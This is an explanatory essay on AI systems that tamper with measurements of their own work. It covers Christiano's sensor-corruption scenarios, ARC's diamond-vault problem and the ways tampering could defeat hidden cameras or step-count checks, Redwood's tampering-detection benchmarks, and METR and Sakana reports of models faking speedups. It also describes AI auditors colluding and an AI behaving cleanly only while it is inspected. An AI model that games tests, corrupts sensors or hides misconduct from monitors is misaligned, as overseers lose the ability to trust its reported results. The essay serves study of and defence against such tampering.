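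A hidden signal tests only the parts of the system that it passes through. The methane observatory could secretly insert simulated plumes into the images that MARS-S2L and its analysts receive, to measure how many they miss. But this would not reveal a fault in the satellite's camera, because the plumes would be added after the camera took the images. If the inserted plumes came from the same simulator as the training data, the test would also share that simulator's mistakes. An unannounced release of real gas avoids both problems, though it costs far more than editing an image.

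## AI systems that interfere with measurements of their own work

The software that designed gravitational-wave detectors fitted its designs to the test frequencies, but it could not change the simulator that scored them. Many AI systems now run on the same computer as the program that grades their work, and some can alter that program or the data it reads. Measurement tampering means making the measured result look good without achieving the outcome people wanted to measure.

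In the two-measurement model, an instrument reads M = T + u, the true quantity plus an error. Developers who can't observe T often train an AI system by rewarding it for a higher M. Raising u by a point then earns as much reward as raising T by a point. Suppose a system can gain 10 points through 100 steps of real improvement, or through five steps that alter the instrument. If each step carries a penalty, training favours the five steps. The measurement is then not independent, because its error should be unrelated to the system being checked, and that system can choose the error.

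### From better numbers to corrupted sensors

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A fall in reported crime is easier to measure than a fall in actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that improve a measured result, so it will help people more with goals that are easy to measure. A police force that used it to reduce complaints could end up hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain.

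People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected choosing measures to become too complex for people as well. They would hand that job to AI systems, which would again pursue something easy to measure.

His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines how this could happen. Companies and armies use AI systems whose work people can no longer follow, so people judge them by results. Early failures are easy to fix. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications to make everything look fine. People respond by penalising any system whose audit later proves false, checking the city with satellites, and installing so many cameras that if one is attacked, a hundred others will show it.

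These fixes work for a long time, while machines take over building the sensors and the network that carries their data. Eventually the machines insert security flaws into some sensors, destroy others and replace the recorded data with favorable data. People can't build better sensors in time. They can judge a new design only by using measurements they already have or by understanding it themselves, and their understanding has fallen too far behind.

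Christiano wrote that he expected a better outcome than the one in this story. In the comments under the 2019 post, he also gave a reason for optimism. He argued that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought this protection would eventually fail, but quite late. Much of the disagreement about measurement tampering is about whether it would pass through such stages, because a system that has to practise on one camera before it can defeat a hundred is likely to get caught.

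### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a simplified version of the problem, in which an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating defences too complicated for the owner to use. For each possible plan, one part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and another part, trained on people's judgements, rates the predicted picture. The system then carries out the highest-rated plan.

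Suppose one plan stops a thief, and another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The camera shows the same picture in both cases, so both plans get the same rating. If plans that allow the swap are easier to find, the system will probably find one of those.

The owner could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, for two reasons. Nobody can be sure in advance that a sufficiently capable system won't defeat them all. If the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system meant to guard it, the arrangement is also dangerous even while it works.

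Adding cameras also helps less if they share a weak point. If a plan has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of three cameras independently, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of fooling all three. But if all the cameras send their pictures through one computer, and the plan has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting that computer, the overall chance is at least 5 per cent however many cameras there are. Two teams measuring methane with the same weather model have a similar problem, except that nobody is searching for their shared error to exploit it.

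In a follow-up post, the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the vault report, considers cleverer defences. The owner could hide some cameras and never train the system to predict what they show. But the system might notice them, or work out from the owner's past behaviour where they are likely to be. A commenter replied that developers control the training data, so a system that learned its plans before the new cameras existed would have no reason to allow for them. That is a good answer if the system stops learning once it is in use, but it is weaker if the system can observe its surroundings.

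The owner could also ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose a fake, such as an X-ray of the room. This fails if the first system has also corrupted the X-ray machine, or if the second AI designs an experiment that produces signs of tampering even when none has occurred.

One way to check whether a discovery of tampering is real is to count the steps it took, on the theory that revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than faking it from scratch. The Alignment Research Center gives a formula that would defeat this test. Suppose tampering that takes N steps to undo takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out. Tampering that took 200 steps would take only 10 to undo, so the test would catch it. Tampering that took 1,600 steps would take 150 to undo, while faking a problem from scratch would take only about 100, so the test could not distinguish the heavily tampered room from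 an untouched one.

The post says such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Its goal is a method that works in the worst case, a much higher standard than a regulator usually applies to an instrument.

### Asking the system what happened

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Developers could add a component, called a reporter, that reads those calculations and answers questions. They would train it on simple scenes where people can see what happened.

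An honest reporter, which translates the system's own picture of events into an answer, would do as well in that training as a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Scene | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in full view | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a fake | "Gone" | "Safe" |

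The training scenes resemble the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so the training score can't distinguish one reporter from the other. If the people labelling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. Feedback can depend only on things the developers observe. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so nobody can reward a correct answer about it. An honest agent and one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept can behave identically throughout training, and so earn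 identical rewards.

The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also leaves room for methods that look inside the model. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one. Researchers use examples without tampering to look for the normal reason the predicted pictures show a diamond. They then test whether the same reason accounts for the picture in a new case. If it doesn't, something may have happened to the diamond or the camera, even if nobody can identify what.

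### Redwood's tests for tampering detectors

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested several detectors that work partly from a model's internal calculations. They built four datasets, in which each example has a text, several measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the true outcome. The untrusted examples include "fake positives", in which every measurement is good but the outcome is bad. A detector has to identify these without access to the true outcomes of untrusted examples.

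The simplest collection represents the vault as short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a list, then runs the actions of a robber and a protector. Three measurements check whether the list contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as one, and whether its description mentions one. In a fake positive, all three checks pass although the diamond is gone. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and earlier actions have altered the other two readings. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 40 per cent were real positives and 10 per cent were fake ones, so the diamond was missing in a fifth of the programs that passed all three checks.

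The second collection contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target but may deceive the auditor instead. The third uses edited texts, and the fourth uses computer functions that can pass every test case and still be wrong.

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Suppose a detector gives two real positives 0.9 and 0.6, and two fakes 0.7 and 0.2. It puts three of the four real-fake pairs in the right order, so it scores 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

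Researchers trained one detector on cases in which the measurements disagree. If two readings indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers hoped that a detector that recognised this partly successful tampering would also recognise tampering that had succeeded completely. It beat simple methods on the vault programs, the stories and the edited texts.

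On the stories, this detector did best but remained far below an almost perfect detector trained on the true outcomes. Some simpler methods did worse than guessing. On the computer functions, the simple methods beat the new ones, but none came close to the detector trained on the true outcomes. On the vault programs, none of the four best methods came close to that detector's performance according to the paper's text, but all four did according to a summary table.

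The researchers and GPT-4 created the examples in these experiments, so no AI tampered with anything. In the stories, GPT-4 also supplied the auditor's findings and decided the true outcome, so one mistake by GPT-4 could affect both the measurements and the answer key.

Roger and colleagues also point out that the edited texts and the functions lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. Real attempts may leave more clues, which would make detection easier. But the Alignment Research Center had already described the opposite case, in which any small change to a plan prevents tampering entirely, so a detector would have no half-successful attempts to learn from.

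The models in these tests had at most 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. Later work has done more to define the problem than to solve it. Friedl and colleagues' theorem shows that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honest answers, which is a reason to keep developing detectors that examine a model's internal calculations.

### Programs that only seemed faster

By 2025, AI models were tampering with measurements on their own. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models asked to speed up programs sometimes made them appear faster without making them faster. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an outsider's attempt to repeat the finding, describes the task on which models cheated most. They had to speed up a program that trains another AI model, while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. METR found cheating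 in nearly 100 per cent of attempts at this task. OpenAI's o3 cheated especially often in METR's tests.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models were aware that cheating went against their users' intentions and cheated anyway. If so, the false timings were not honest errors, though low figures in a methane inventory can be. The conclusion depends on interpreting what models write, and a model's account of its behaviour may not match what caused it.

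METR used an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating there too. In a separate study, METR gave models clues to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the writing almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. That suggests complicated cheating is harder to hide than simple cheating, as long as models need to write out their reasoning. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist for its confidence in the GPT-5 results, so this check depended partly on the company whose model METR was reviewing.

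A gap between a test score and real quality doesn't always come from tampering. When METR had an AI agent write code for real software projects, the code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. The agent could have done exactly what the tests required, since no set of tests covers everything that reviewers care about.

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written much faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). Outsiders reran the code and found that it was slow, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a weakness in the company's evaluation. The outsiders could detect the false result without knowing how the system had produced it, because they ran the code on computers that the system had never had access to.

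### When AI agents check one another

An AI reviewer provides a second measurement only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the agent it checks. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the mistakes are unrelated. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models.

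Suppose three AI reviewers each approve a false result one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three approve it one time in a thousand. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve it one time in ten, and the second and third reviewers catch no false results that the first one missed.

Christiano argued in 2019 that a system for suppressing bad behaviour has to understand more than the systems it polices. If that system is also made up of AIs that people select for seeming trustworthy, it faces the same pressure to look good. In his 2021 story, people have two sorts of AI auditor. Ordinary ones say there is no problem, while sceptical ones always say there is one but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. People learn nothing from either verdict, because it would be the same whatever the factory was doing.

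People can test whether a reviewer's verdicts are reliable by secretly giving it results they know to be false, much as researchers test methane satellites by releasing a metered amount of gas. To measure shared mistakes, they can give several reviewers the same false results and count how many they all approve. Reviewers shouldn't see each other's verdicts, so that one reviewer's mistake can't influence the rest.

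### Clocks and satellites that other people own

All the cheating that METR and Sakana's critics documented happened in software, which is a fair reason to doubt that it is a good guide to physical instruments. A program may be able to change the timer on its own computer but not a stopwatch in someone's hand. A methane satellite is even harder to reach, since an AI running an oil field would have to break into a spacecraft or a data centre that belongs to someone else.

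A stopwatch is a good check on claims about speed. If a company says its AI has cut a program's running time from 100 seconds to one, a person can easily test that even if her timing is off by a third of a second. She can also check a cut from 1 second to 0.98 by timing a thousand runs together, which should take 980 seconds instead of 1,000. But timing doesn't show whether the program did the work. To find out, she has to run it on new data and check the answers on another computer.

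The reruns of Sakana's code are the best evidence for the sceptic, since an ordinary check on outside computers was enough to expose the false claims. Christiano's point about early hints also favours the sceptic, because breaking into a satellite would take many steps, any of which could alert its owner.

People may give AI systems control of the instruments, in which case the systems would not need to break into them. One satellite's software already decides whether to take a picture, and the UN's methane model selects which images its analysts see. Neither program has a stake in what it measures, and there is no sign that either has tampered with anything. The risk of tampering would be greater if the same AI model ran both the oil field and the satellite, or if the satellite software's developers rewarded it for reporting low emissions.

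An AI can also mislead the people who read an instrument without tampering with it. Volkswagen's software cheated the official emissions test without altering the gas analyser. Similarly, an AI that could tell when an inspection was under way could run a factory cleanly until the inspection ended. An independently owned satellite would then correctly measure unusually low emissions, so its owners would also have to keep the measurement time secret.

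The evidence therefore still supports only separate parts of the reply. AI systems have cheated on measurements they could reach, and AI systems have begun to operate instruments in orbit, but METR and Sakana's critics did not document an AI falsifying a physical instrument's reading of the AI's own work.
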